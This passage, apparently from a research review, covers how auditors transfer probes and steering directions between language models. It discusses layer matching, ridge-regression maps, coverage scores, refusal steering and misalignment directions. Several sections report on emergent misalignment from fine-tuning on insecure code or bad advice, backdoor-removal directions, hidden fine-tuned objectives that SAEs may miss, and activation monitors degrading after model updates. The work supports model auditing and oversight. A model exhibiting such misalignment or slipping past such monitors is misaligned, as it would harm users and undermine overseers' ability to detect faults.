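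The depths behind these averages varied widely between models. Deception had a mean depth of 0.78 but a median of 0.96, so its layer was near the end in at least half of the models and much earlier in others. Part of this pattern comes from the method, which always ends a model's deepest segment at the last layer. Human raters also judged only about 63% of the deception pairs valid, because many of the contrasting passages expressed the opposite of deception rather than just its absence.

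Even within one family, whether relative depth rises or falls with model size depends on which segment researchers count. Henry measured eight Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The average relative depth of concepts' shallowest segments fell unevenly from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.41 in the largest, while the average for their strongest segments rose from 0.73 to 0.87.

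Henry's companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), predicted that seven concepts would come in a consistent order across model designs, and tested this on 29 models. The median Kendall's τ (the share of concept pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was about 0.05, close to chance, and the paper reports the prediction as not supported. Another of Henry's papers used all 17 concepts and a different rule for choosing the layer, and got a median of 0.40, or about 70% of pairs in the same order. Individual concepts changed rank substantially between methods. Exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of data, was the deepest concept by one rule and twelfth of 17 by another.

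The contrast with the word properties may come from the concepts themselves. How common a word is can be read almost directly from the word, while its pleasantness depends on its meaning, so it makes sense for frequency to come first. There is no obvious reason for a model to detect a passage's urgency before its sarcasm.

### Matching one layer to several

All of these comparisons assume that a layer in one model has a single counterpart in another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, dropped this assumption. Their method, MATCHA, rebuilds each target layer from a weighted mix of source layers:

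mixed activation for target layer ℓ = αₗ₁x₁ + αₗ₂x₂ + … 

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the source model's activations at each layer, and the weights α for one target layer are positive and add up to 1. Target layer 14 might, for example, draw half of its mix from source layer 15 and the rest from layers 14 and 16. A second map, shared by all layers, then converts the mix into the target's coordinates. A small network computes the weights afresh for each prompt, so the matching can change with the input.

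Sudakov and colleagues trained this on about a thousand conversations for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The learned weights mostly matched layers at similar relative depths, early with early and late with late, but each target layer was matched to several neighboring source layers rather than just one. When the two models had different numbers of layers, the middle layers departed from this pattern. The pattern was also less clear for pairs that included Gemma.

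To measure the benefit, the paper compared MATCHA with a version that paired layers by relative depth but was otherwise identical. Using 300 test prompts, it checked how often a mapped activation was closer to the target's real activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other prompt.

| Source and target | Relative depth | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.76 | 0.85 |
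| Smaller to larger | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Relative depth was the strongest alternative to MATCHA overall, so it is a reasonable first guess. MATCHA's advantage was largest between families, where an auditor would most want help. But better reconstruction did not always make probes transfer much better. When Sudakov and colleagues used the two kinds of map to apply one model's hallucination probe to another model's activations, MATCHA improved the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.68 for models of similar size, but only from 0.654 to 0.658 when the activations came from the larger model.

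The bands also don't prove that a mechanism in one layer of the target is spread over several layers of the source. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighboring layers hold much the same information, and averaging them may reduce errors even where a single layer is the true counterpart. Versions with fixed weights did worse than those that adjusted to the prompt, which suggests that the best match depends on the input. Poulis and colleagues similarly found that the best layer for truth probes changed with the kind of statement.

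### Where an intervention works

To steer a model, an auditor needs a layer where steering has an effect, which may not be the layer where a property is easiest to read. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested where steering affects refusal in 11 models. In each model, they took the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, added it at one of three depths, tried five strengths, and recorded the highest share of harmless requests the model refused.

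| Model | Depth 0.25 | Depth 0.5 | Depth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini | 58% | 94% | 97% |
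| Mistral-7B | 5% | 20% | 6% |

Steering at half depth made nine of the 11 models refuse at least half of the harmless requests. Mistral-7B responded weakly at every depth, perhaps because it rarely refuses; without steering, it refused only 9% of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-72B is the more worrying exception. An auditor who knew that half depth works in Qwen2.5-7B and tried only that depth in the larger model would see no refusals at any steering strength. They could easily conclude that the model has no refusal direction, even though steering at three quarters of its depth makes it refuse every request.

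No single depth suits all the models. A relative depth of three quarters works in Qwen2.5-72B but almost completely fails in Llama-3.1-8B. Armstrong and colleagues tested only three depths, so they cannot say where the effect begins or ends in each model, and a layer between two of the tested depths might work better than either.

Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in earlier models too, finding where a model stores a fact does not necessarily show where an edit to that fact will work.

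Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) give a recent example in *The Signs Were Always There*, where locating, reading and steering each point to different layers. They describe a concept by which numbers in the residual stream are positive and which are negative. In eight models, including two that are not transformers, they corrupted the subject of a question and then restored the original signs at a single layer. Doing this within the first 15% of the layers typically recovered 94% to 100% of the lost probability of the right answer. But they could read the answer itself from the signs only much later, with the best results at 74% to 89% of depth. In the early layers, the stream still mostly holds the subject, so restoring it gives the model its question back and does not show that the model has already found the answer.

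Making a model talk about a concept required another intervention. In the four language models where Nalagatla and colleagues tested steering, the numbers most useful for detecting a concept were almost unrelated to those most useful for promoting it, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. Flipping the signs of the numbers used for detection suppressed the concept, but pushing them further in the expected direction did not produce it. Adding a separate promoting pattern across a band of middle layers produced the concept in fluent text 60% to 77% of the time.

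The way researchers score an intervention can also affect which layer looks best. Henry removed concept directions from 29 models and measured how much of the concept remained at the last layer. Removing the direction just after a segment worked better than removing it at the segment's peak in 69% of cases. But the layer after a segment is also deeper, so the model has fewer layers left to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared that layer with others at nearly the same depth, removing the direction there worked better in 53% of cases, no better than chance.

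Choosing the wrong layer can also mean using the wrong direction. Henry found that a concept's direction turns as it passes through a segment, with an average cosine of only 0.29 between the directions at the two ends. Two separate estimates at the same layer agreed at about 0.97 in most of the models Henry checked, so measurement error is unlikely to explain much of the turn. An auditor who builds a direction at one layer and applies it several layers away may therefore see no effect even if both layers represent the concept well.

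Checking every layer is easy for probes, because one run of the model produces the activations for every layer. Steering takes more work, because the auditor has to generate new answers for each layer and steering strength. Even so, trying a few depths is better than fixing one in advance. In Qwen2.5-72B, trying three depths was enough to find the refusal direction, which trying only half depth would have missed.

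## Can a probe or steering direction be carried into another model?

An auditor who has found a promising layer in a new model still needs a probe or steering direction to use there. The auditor could build one from scratch, or translate one from a model that has already been studied into the new model's coordinates.

### How to carry a tool

Suppose an auditor has a refusal direction for Llama-3.1-8B, the source, and wants to steer Gemma-2-9B, the target. With white-box access to both, the auditor would:

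1. run both models on the same unlabeled prompts and record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, at one chosen layer in each model;
2. fit a map that predicts the target's activations from the source's;
3. put the source's direction through the map to get a carried direction in the target's coordinates;
4. steer the target with the carried direction, with its native direction, and with random directions of the same size, and compare the effects.

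Put the source's activations in a table X and the target's in a table Y, with one row per prompt, and subtract each column's mean. Researchers usually fit the map by ridge regression, which finds the table of weights W that minimizes

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the balance. The fit needs the second term because predicting each number in Gemma's stream takes 4,096 weights, one for each number in Llama's stream, and researchers often have only a few thousand prompts. This term keeps the map's output small where the prompts give little evidence.

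If t is the source direction, the carried direction is tW. To judge it, researchers compute recovery:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of native tool − effect of no tool)

If the target refuses 2% of harmless requests without steering, 82% with its native direction and 42% with the carried one, recovery is 40/80, or 50%. Recovery exceeds 100% if the carried tool works better than the native one, and is negative if it works worse than no tool.

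Recovery means little when the native tool barely beats the baseline. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Agarwal, 2026) tested concept directions carried between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Steering succeeded 71.0% of the time with carried directions and 68.0% with native ones, against a baseline of 65.7%. The formula would give a recovery of 230%, although the advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

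### The first transfers

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues carried directions for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained each map between models on data from the task itself, so their results do not show whether a map trained on ordinary text would work.

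Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*) fitted a map between two sizes of Llama 3 or GPT-2 without running any prompts. They used the output weights of 100,000 tokens that the two sizes shared. With this map, they steered Llama-3-8B using directions from the 1B and 3B models for behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed early study, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. For pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families, they trained one map from the small model to the large one and another back, penalizing round trips that didn't return the original activation. They then ran the first layers of one model, mapped the activations, and ran the other model's remaining layers on the result. Starting in Gemma-2-2B and finishing in Gemma-2-9B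 gave a prediction error (loss) 39% higher than the 9B model's own. In the other direction, the error was 8% higher than the 2B model's own. The smaller model had evidently not computed everything the larger one's later layers use.

Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to activations mapped down from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M. Steering directions transferred less reliably. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma answer in a particular European language and carried them between the 2B and 9B models. For some languages the carried direction worked about as well as the target model's own, and for others it hardly worked at all. Directions for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

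They also transferred whole SAEs, which did worse than SAEs trained on the target model but gave a useful starting point for training a new one. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one that fires on the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Safety-relevant features probably belong to the second group, so an auditor could not rely on the average transfer result.

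### A test on 110 pairs of models

In the largest test so far, a November 2026 study, Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction for steering and a correctness direction for choosing answers between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models. The models come from five families and have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The study also compared steering at three depths.

For refusal, they used the same kind of direction as in the depth comparison, built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They counted how many of 64 other harmless requests the direction made the target refuse, detecting refusals by phrases such as "I can't". Mistral-7B rarely refuses, so they used it only as a source, which left 100 pairs.

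To find the correctness direction, they averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers across 50 multiple-choice questions. They then answered new questions by scoring each option with this direction and choosing the highest. They compared the results with the model's ordinary method, which is to choose the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

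They mainly varied the prompts used to fit the map. The general set had 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including mathematics, law and programming. They added unlabeled task prompts, of the kind the tool works on, to this set. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, and for correctness, they were the answer options to 200 questions from each benchmark.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness on ARC | Correctness on TruthfulQA |
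|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Task prompts alone | 101% | 87% | 99% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Mathematics problems alone | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| None (a random direction in the target) | 1% | −150% | −6% |

The numbers are average recovery. A random direction scores −150% on ARC because answers picked with it are worse than the model's unaided answers. When Armstrong and colleagues put random source directions through the general map, these recovered 0% of the refusal effect, so the real direction's success is not due to the map turning every input into something that causes refusals.

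Without task prompts in the map, average refusal recovery depended heavily on the target, ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B. With task prompts, it was at least 97% in every target. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough for an average of 102%, although one of the 500 runs reached only 44%. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B and asked it to name three jobs related to computer programming. The model listed the jobs as usual with the general map, but when the map included task prompts, it refused in the same words as under its own refusal direction.

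The task prompts have to match the tool's inputs in format as well as topic. The general set already included 600 ARC questions, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. The correctness direction is applied to activations after a question and a proposed answer, but the general set contained only the questions.

Armstrong and colleagues measured the 102% recovery at one strength per target, the lowest tested strength at which the native direction made the model refuse at least half of the harmless requests. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery with task prompts was 95%, so the 102% figure does not mean that carried directions are better than native ones. They used the native direction to choose that strength and to check the layer. An auditor without a native tool would have to find the strength and layer in some other way.

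### How the map's prompts determine what transfers

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a proposition about ridge regression. Suppose the target's activations y are a linear function of the source's activations x, plus noise, on all the prompts used for the map and the tool:

y = xA + b + noise

The native tool is then tA on average. The carried tool differs from it, on average, by

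−λ t (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ A

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. XᵀX records how much the map's prompts vary along each direction. The more they vary along t, the smaller the error.

A model with only two axes shows how this works. Assume that the target uses the same coordinates as the source, so A changes nothing. Let an axis's data strength s be the sum of the prompts' squared deviations from their average along that axis. The map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of a tool's length along the axis. If the strengths are 100 and 1 and the penalty λ is 10, then

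first axis: 100/(100 + 10) = 0.91

second axis: 1/(1 + 10) = 0.09

A tool that points along the first axis keeps 0.91 of its length, and one that points along the second keeps 0.09.

Shrinking alone would do little harm, because researchers rescale a carried tool before using it. But the map also adds noise, and rescaling enlarges the noise along with the tool. The noise in each target coordinate is proportional to √s/(s + λ), which is 0.09 for both axes (10/110 and 1/11), so the first tool is ten times as strong relative to the noise as the second. A tool that lies equally along both axes also rotates. The direction (1, 1) becomes (0.91, 0.09), which is 39° from its correct direction.

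If we add prompts that vary along the second axis until its strength is also 100, both axes keep 0.91 and the diagonal tool points the right way again. The harmful and harmless instructions likewise add variation along the refusal direction.

The coverage score c is the share of a tool's length that remains:

c = ‖t (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX‖ / ‖t‖

For the diagonal tool in the first example, c is 0.65. The proposition also limits the angle between the average carried tool and the average native one:

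sin(angle) ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

Here κ is at least 1, and it is large when A shrinks this tool much more than other directions. The refusal direction's average coverage was 0.88 without task prompts and 0.995 with them. In the best case, κ = 1, those coverages allow errors of up to 28° and 6°, respectively.

Coverage behaved almost like a threshold. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99%, compared with 4% for runs below 0.8. For correctness on ARC, task prompts raised coverage only from 0.58 to 0.83, which fits the lower recovery of 88%.

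An auditor can compute the coverage score without labels from the target, and could use it to reject a map before trusting any result from it. But a high score does not show that the target has the property, because the formula uses the source's activations and λ and assumes that the two models correspond. Among pairs whose maps used the same general prompts, coverage had almost no relation to how well the refusal direction transferred (rank correlation −0.05).

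Armstrong and colleagues used a second measure, which needs no labels, to choose between sources. They replaced the target's activations on ordinary prompts with activations mapped from each source and recorded how much the target's next-token predictions changed. For each target, they used the source that caused the smallest change. With the general map, this raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Always choosing the best source would have given 80%.

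### Why maps fail in new domains

An earlier study by some of the same researchers seemed to show that a map works for only one kind of reasoning. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps for 20 pairs of models, either on TruthfulQA or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured the fit by

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared deviation from the average activation)

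where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On new questions from the same benchmark, R² averaged 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for GSM8K. When they used the TruthfulQA maps on GSM8K, it fell to −3.83, and in the other direction to −1.73. It was negative in both directions for all 20 pairs. They concluded that models keep verbal and mathematical reasoning in separate regions of activation space, at right angles to each other.

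The November study gives a simpler explanation, which is that the maps failed because they were used outside the range of their data. Maps fitted on one domain again failed elsewhere, with an average R² of 0.48 on their own domain and −1.94 on others. But one map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47, almost as good as nine specialized maps. A single linear map could not have done so well if the two kinds of reasoning needed incompatible maps. Fitting on more domains was not enough to prevent failures on new ones, since maps fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth.

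A tool may still work when R² is poor, because R² also counts errors in the predicted average, which cancel out when an auditor carries a direction. A good R² also doesn't show that a map will be useful for changing behavior. *Thinking in Different Spaces* took questions that one model answered correctly and another answered wrongly, and blended the first model's mapped activations into the second. With the best settings, this corrected about 25% of the wrong answers on each benchmark. That figure is probably too high, because it reflects the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths tried for each pair. Across pairs, the correction rate had almost no relation to R² (correlation −0.07).

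The same study found that a pure rotation gave an R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA and −1.29 on GSM8K, worse than a map fitted on mismatched questions. Predicting a whole activation requires the right average and scale, and a rotation can supply neither. Murphy and Brostow could still steer models successfully with rotated word directions because steering requires only that the direction be right.

Coverage also affects how to interpret a failed transfer. Jiralerspong and Bricken counted a feature as exclusive to Qwen or Llama if a linear map could not carry its effect into the other model. A failed transfer is good evidence of exclusivity only if the data used to fit the map covered the feature's topic. A map fitted without politically sensitive text might fail to carry a political direction between two models that both have it.

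### Using shared prompts as landmarks

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, carried directions without fitting a map. They ran 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, through every model. They described each direction by its cosine with each of the 300 anchor activations, which gave a list of 300 numbers that means the same thing in every model. They averaged these lists over four source models. To turn the average list c into a direction in a fifth model, they added up that model's anchor activations aᵢ, weighted by the list:

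carried direction = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₃₀₀a₃₀₀

The tests covered ten properties, such as refusal, sycophancy and sentiment. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, different models' lists for the same property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Probes trained on the other models' lists had an average AUROC of 0.95 on a held-out model from this group. Carrying the refusal direction into another model raised its refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points on new datasets.

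The average AUROC probably overstates how well the probes detect the properties themselves. For four of the ten properties, the two kinds of example came from different datasets. The toxicity probe was tested on separating toxic comments from news articles, and its score rounded to 1.00. The average was 0.77 for separating anger from joy within one dataset. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer by how well its labeled directions agreed with those of other models, so their procedure seems to have used some labels from the held-out model after all.

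Gemma was the exception. Its lists had an average cosine of only 0.19 with those of the other four families, and the sycophancy probe scored 0.79 in Gemma and 1.00 in each of the others. These low scores probably come at least partly from the anchor method, so they may not mean that Gemma represents these properties differently. With a fitted map and task prompts, refusal recovery was at least 97% in all three Gemma models that Armstrong and colleagues tested. Cosines between raw activations can depend heavily on a few very large numbers, which a fitted map can rescale.

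### Probes and steering directions transfer differently

The best direction for reading a concept from a model is usually not the best one for steering it, though researchers often use the same direction for both. Suppose a model represents each statement with two numbers, where the first is truth plus sentence length and the second is length alone. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first, (1, −1), reads truth perfectly. But true and false statements of equal length differ only in the first number, so the right direction for steering is (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction would also change how the model represents length.

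Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with a series of directions

w = (Σ + γI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the two classes and Σ records how much examples of the same class vary. When γ is very large, w points along the plain difference of averages. As γ gets smaller, w increasingly avoids directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot. They compared steering at equal side effects, measured by how much it changed the model's predictions on neutral text.

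For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. The truthfulness result fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that similarly accurate truth directions can steer very differently.

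The two uses also require different maps. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A, except that the first is twice as large. A steering direction (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B, because B needs a change twice as large in its first number. A probe that adds the two numbers in A becomes (0.5, 1) in B, because it must first halve B's first number. In general, if M is the map from A to B and N the map from B to A, written as matrices that multiply column vectors,

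carried steering direction = M × (direction in A)

carried probe = Nᵀ × (probe in A)

The two formulas give the same result with a rotation but not with ridge regression. An auditor who used the wrong formula could see a good tool fail.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts and carried probes and steering directions between all pairs of the three models, which gave 12 comparisons for the two concepts. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's AUROC above chance. Carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the matching probe. Part of this gap comes from measuring probes by AUROC, which changes little near its maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Most of the individual comparisons were inconclusive by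 the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, so they describe the result as a tendency.

Errors in the maps may explain some of the lost steering effect. The maps predicted activations fairly well on neutral text (R² of 0.48 to 0.70) but less well on the texts about truth and sentiment (0.13 to 0.47). Armstrong and colleagues' map, which recovered only 54% of refusal steering, was also fitted only on ordinary text. If the narrow range of text is the cause here too, adding unlabeled true and false answers to it should recover much of the loss.

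### When random directions work almost as well

The main evidence against carrying steering directions into another model is Syed's *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that a model develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Syed trained four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then put code into answers to unrelated questions. On 115 prompts, mostly not about coding, each original model did this 4 times, and each retrained model did it 43 to 76 times.

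For each model, Syed subtracted the original model's average activations from the retrained model's to get a misalignment direction. Subtracting this direction while the retrained model ran reduced the number of answers containing code by 21 to 51. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same size had little effect. In Gemma, one of four random seeds failed this check.

Syed then carried the directions between models using ridge regression. In 6 of the 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction reduced the number of answers containing code by 13 to 46. But in all six pairs, a random direction of the same size produced at least half of that reduction. Syed concludes that the carried directions disrupted the target model generally rather than acting specifically on its misalignment.

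The two studies differ in many ways that could explain why they disagree:

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Syed |
|---|---|---|
| What steering should do | Cause refusals | Reduce unwanted code |
| Size of models | 1 to 72 billion parameters | 1 to 3 billion parameters |
| Layer | Halfway, or three quarters in one model | Last |
| Prompts used to fit the map | Up to 5,912 for refusal | 115 |
| Tokens changed | Every token | Last token of the prompt |
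| Size of the added direction | The same for every direction in a target | Depends on the length of the carried direction |

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Three of Syed's four models started from Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, which are also among the 11 models Armstrong and colleagues tested. With task prompts, average recovery in the two smallest targets was 97% and 102%.

The choice of layer may have contributed. In the November study, maps were less accurate at the last layer (R² of 0.32) than halfway through the model (0.48). But Syed's native directions worked at the last layer and mostly passed the random-direction test there, so steering at that layer can be specific. Murphy and Brostow also successfully transferred word directions at 87% of depth.

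The prompts are a more plausible explanation. Syed used only 115 prompts to fit maps between streams with more than a thousand numbers. Syed also says that the maps used "aligned activations", which appears to mean activations from the models before they were trained on insecure code. If so, the data contained no examples of the change that the misalignment direction describes, and by the coverage argument, the carried direction could have been mostly noise. Computing a coverage score for these maps would test this explanation directly.

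The length of the directions could explain why random ones had such large effects. In Llama, random directions matched in length to the native direction did almost nothing, but those matched to the direction carried from Qwen produced at least half of a 46-answer reduction. Both sets were random, so the most likely difference is that the carried direction was longer. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every direction to the same length before adding it.

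A random-direction test is most important when success means that a behavior disappears. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from adding code it doesn't need, but a random direction is unlikely to produce a polite refusal. Sadeghi and Becker saw a mild effect from random directions when they steered models toward saying "I don't know". On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, random directions increased abstention by 1 to 9 percentage points, compared with 18 to 44 for the real direction.

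Misalignment may also transfer less well than refusal. Developers train nearly all chat models to refuse, and Murphy and Brostow's word directions describe outputs that all their models can produce, but a recently trained fault might take a different form in each family. To separate these explanations, someone could repeat Syed's experiment using a middle layer and directions of equal length, and include activations from the retrained models in the data used to fit the map. If the carried directions still did no better than random ones, that would suggest the four families had learned the same bad behavior in different ways.

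## Does transfer work better between closely related models?

Syed's cross-family directions worked little better than random ones, but auditors often have an easier task because the new model descends from one they have already studied. A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates, so an auditor can try an existing probe or direction without fitting a map between the two models. Models of different sizes in the same family do not inherit coordinates from each other, nor does a model that only learned from another model's outputs.

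### A fine-tuned model and its base

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and applied them to modified copies of the same models. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left AUROC below 0.70 in about one case in seven. Across all the modifications, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes for personal information, but in 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones with similar wording.

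The fine-tuned models had usually kept the information but represented it differently. New probes trained on the modified models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also used unlabeled prompts to fit a map from each modified model's activations back to the original's, and this repaired the old probes in all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion for a repair was lenient: recovering half of the lost AUROC or raising the score above 0.70. However, the personal-information probes returned to about their original level. A map can be worth fitting even between a model and its own fine-tuned version.

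SAEs seem to transfer better between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, at least by the usual test. Researchers replace a model's activations with the SAE's copy of them and measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B raised the loss by 0.863 in that model and 0.886 in its chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base-trained SAEs did almost as well in a Gemma 2 chat model as SAEs trained on the chat model itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same, except at the deepest layer, in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relied on this kind of transfer to study fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o with an SAE trained on the base version.

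Two SAEs can have similar losses but differ in ways that matter to an auditor. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), base SAEs and SAEs trained further on chat data gave similar losses in a Gemma chat model. But the base SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction less accurately, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.86 (about 31° off), compared with 0.98 (11°) for the chat SAEs. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and adds a few new ones that hardly affect next-token prediction. If so, a base SAE would lack the new features, which could include a hidden objective learned during fine-tuning, and the loss would barely reveal the gap.

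Training a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of a model can reveal features new to the chat version, but it may also make shared features look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the penalty on active features can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model uses that feature. The paper tests for this by finding the scale at which the feature's chat direction best helps reconstruct the base model's activations. A scale near zero suggests that the feature is new.

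### Two fine-tunes of the same model

Emergent misalignment is a useful test because researchers can produce it in copies of one model by training them on different data. Soligo and colleagues did this in 2025 with a Qwen2.5 model and computed a misalignment direction for each copy. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Removing one copy's direction reduced that copy's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two copies trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

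The copies may share components as well as directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked the attention heads in each copy by how far each head moved the model toward misalignment, and the same three heads were in the top five in all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of a copy's top five heads reduced the share of misaligned answers from 39–51% to 11–23%. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left it at 34–55%.

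The researchers then moved the three shared heads' outputs from one copy to another. This produced 0.59 to 1.19 times the heads' own effect on the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers. The final tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consisted of bad advice.

The type of data matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared advice with insecure code, and also rewrote some datasets as code without changing their content. One dataset taught unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

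| Model | Training data of the two copies | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice; unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice; the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice; unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

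They tested reuse in the Olmo copy trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code copy increased it to 15.28%. An auditor who used the insecure-code direction here, assuming that one direction works for all copies of a model, would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

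The near-zero cosine explains why removing the insecure-code direction did not help, since that leaves the medical direction almost intact. It does not explain why misalignment rose. The comparison did not include removing a random direction, so part of the rise could come from disturbing the model in general.

### One direction or a shared subspace?

Nadaf proposes that different kinds of bad data draw on something the model already has. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. He used the differences between the activations to build a small persona subspace, meaning a few directions and all their combinations. The subspaces for code, medicine, finance and sports overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 by chance.

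He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing this persona subspace from its activations, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing it after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

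Li and colleagues argue against explanations based on a persona. They found that fine-tuned models misbehaved less on prompts whose activations in the base model were further from those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 across four models. When they told the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation averaged −0.08, although it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

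The two accounts could both be right if the shared structure has several dimensions. Suppose it is a plane, and training on bad medical advice moves a model along (1, 0) while training on insecure code moves it along (0, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0, and removing one leaves the other unchanged. Nadaf found close agreement between three fine-tuned copies (0.90, against 0.11 for random changes), but all three had learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found high cosines in that case.

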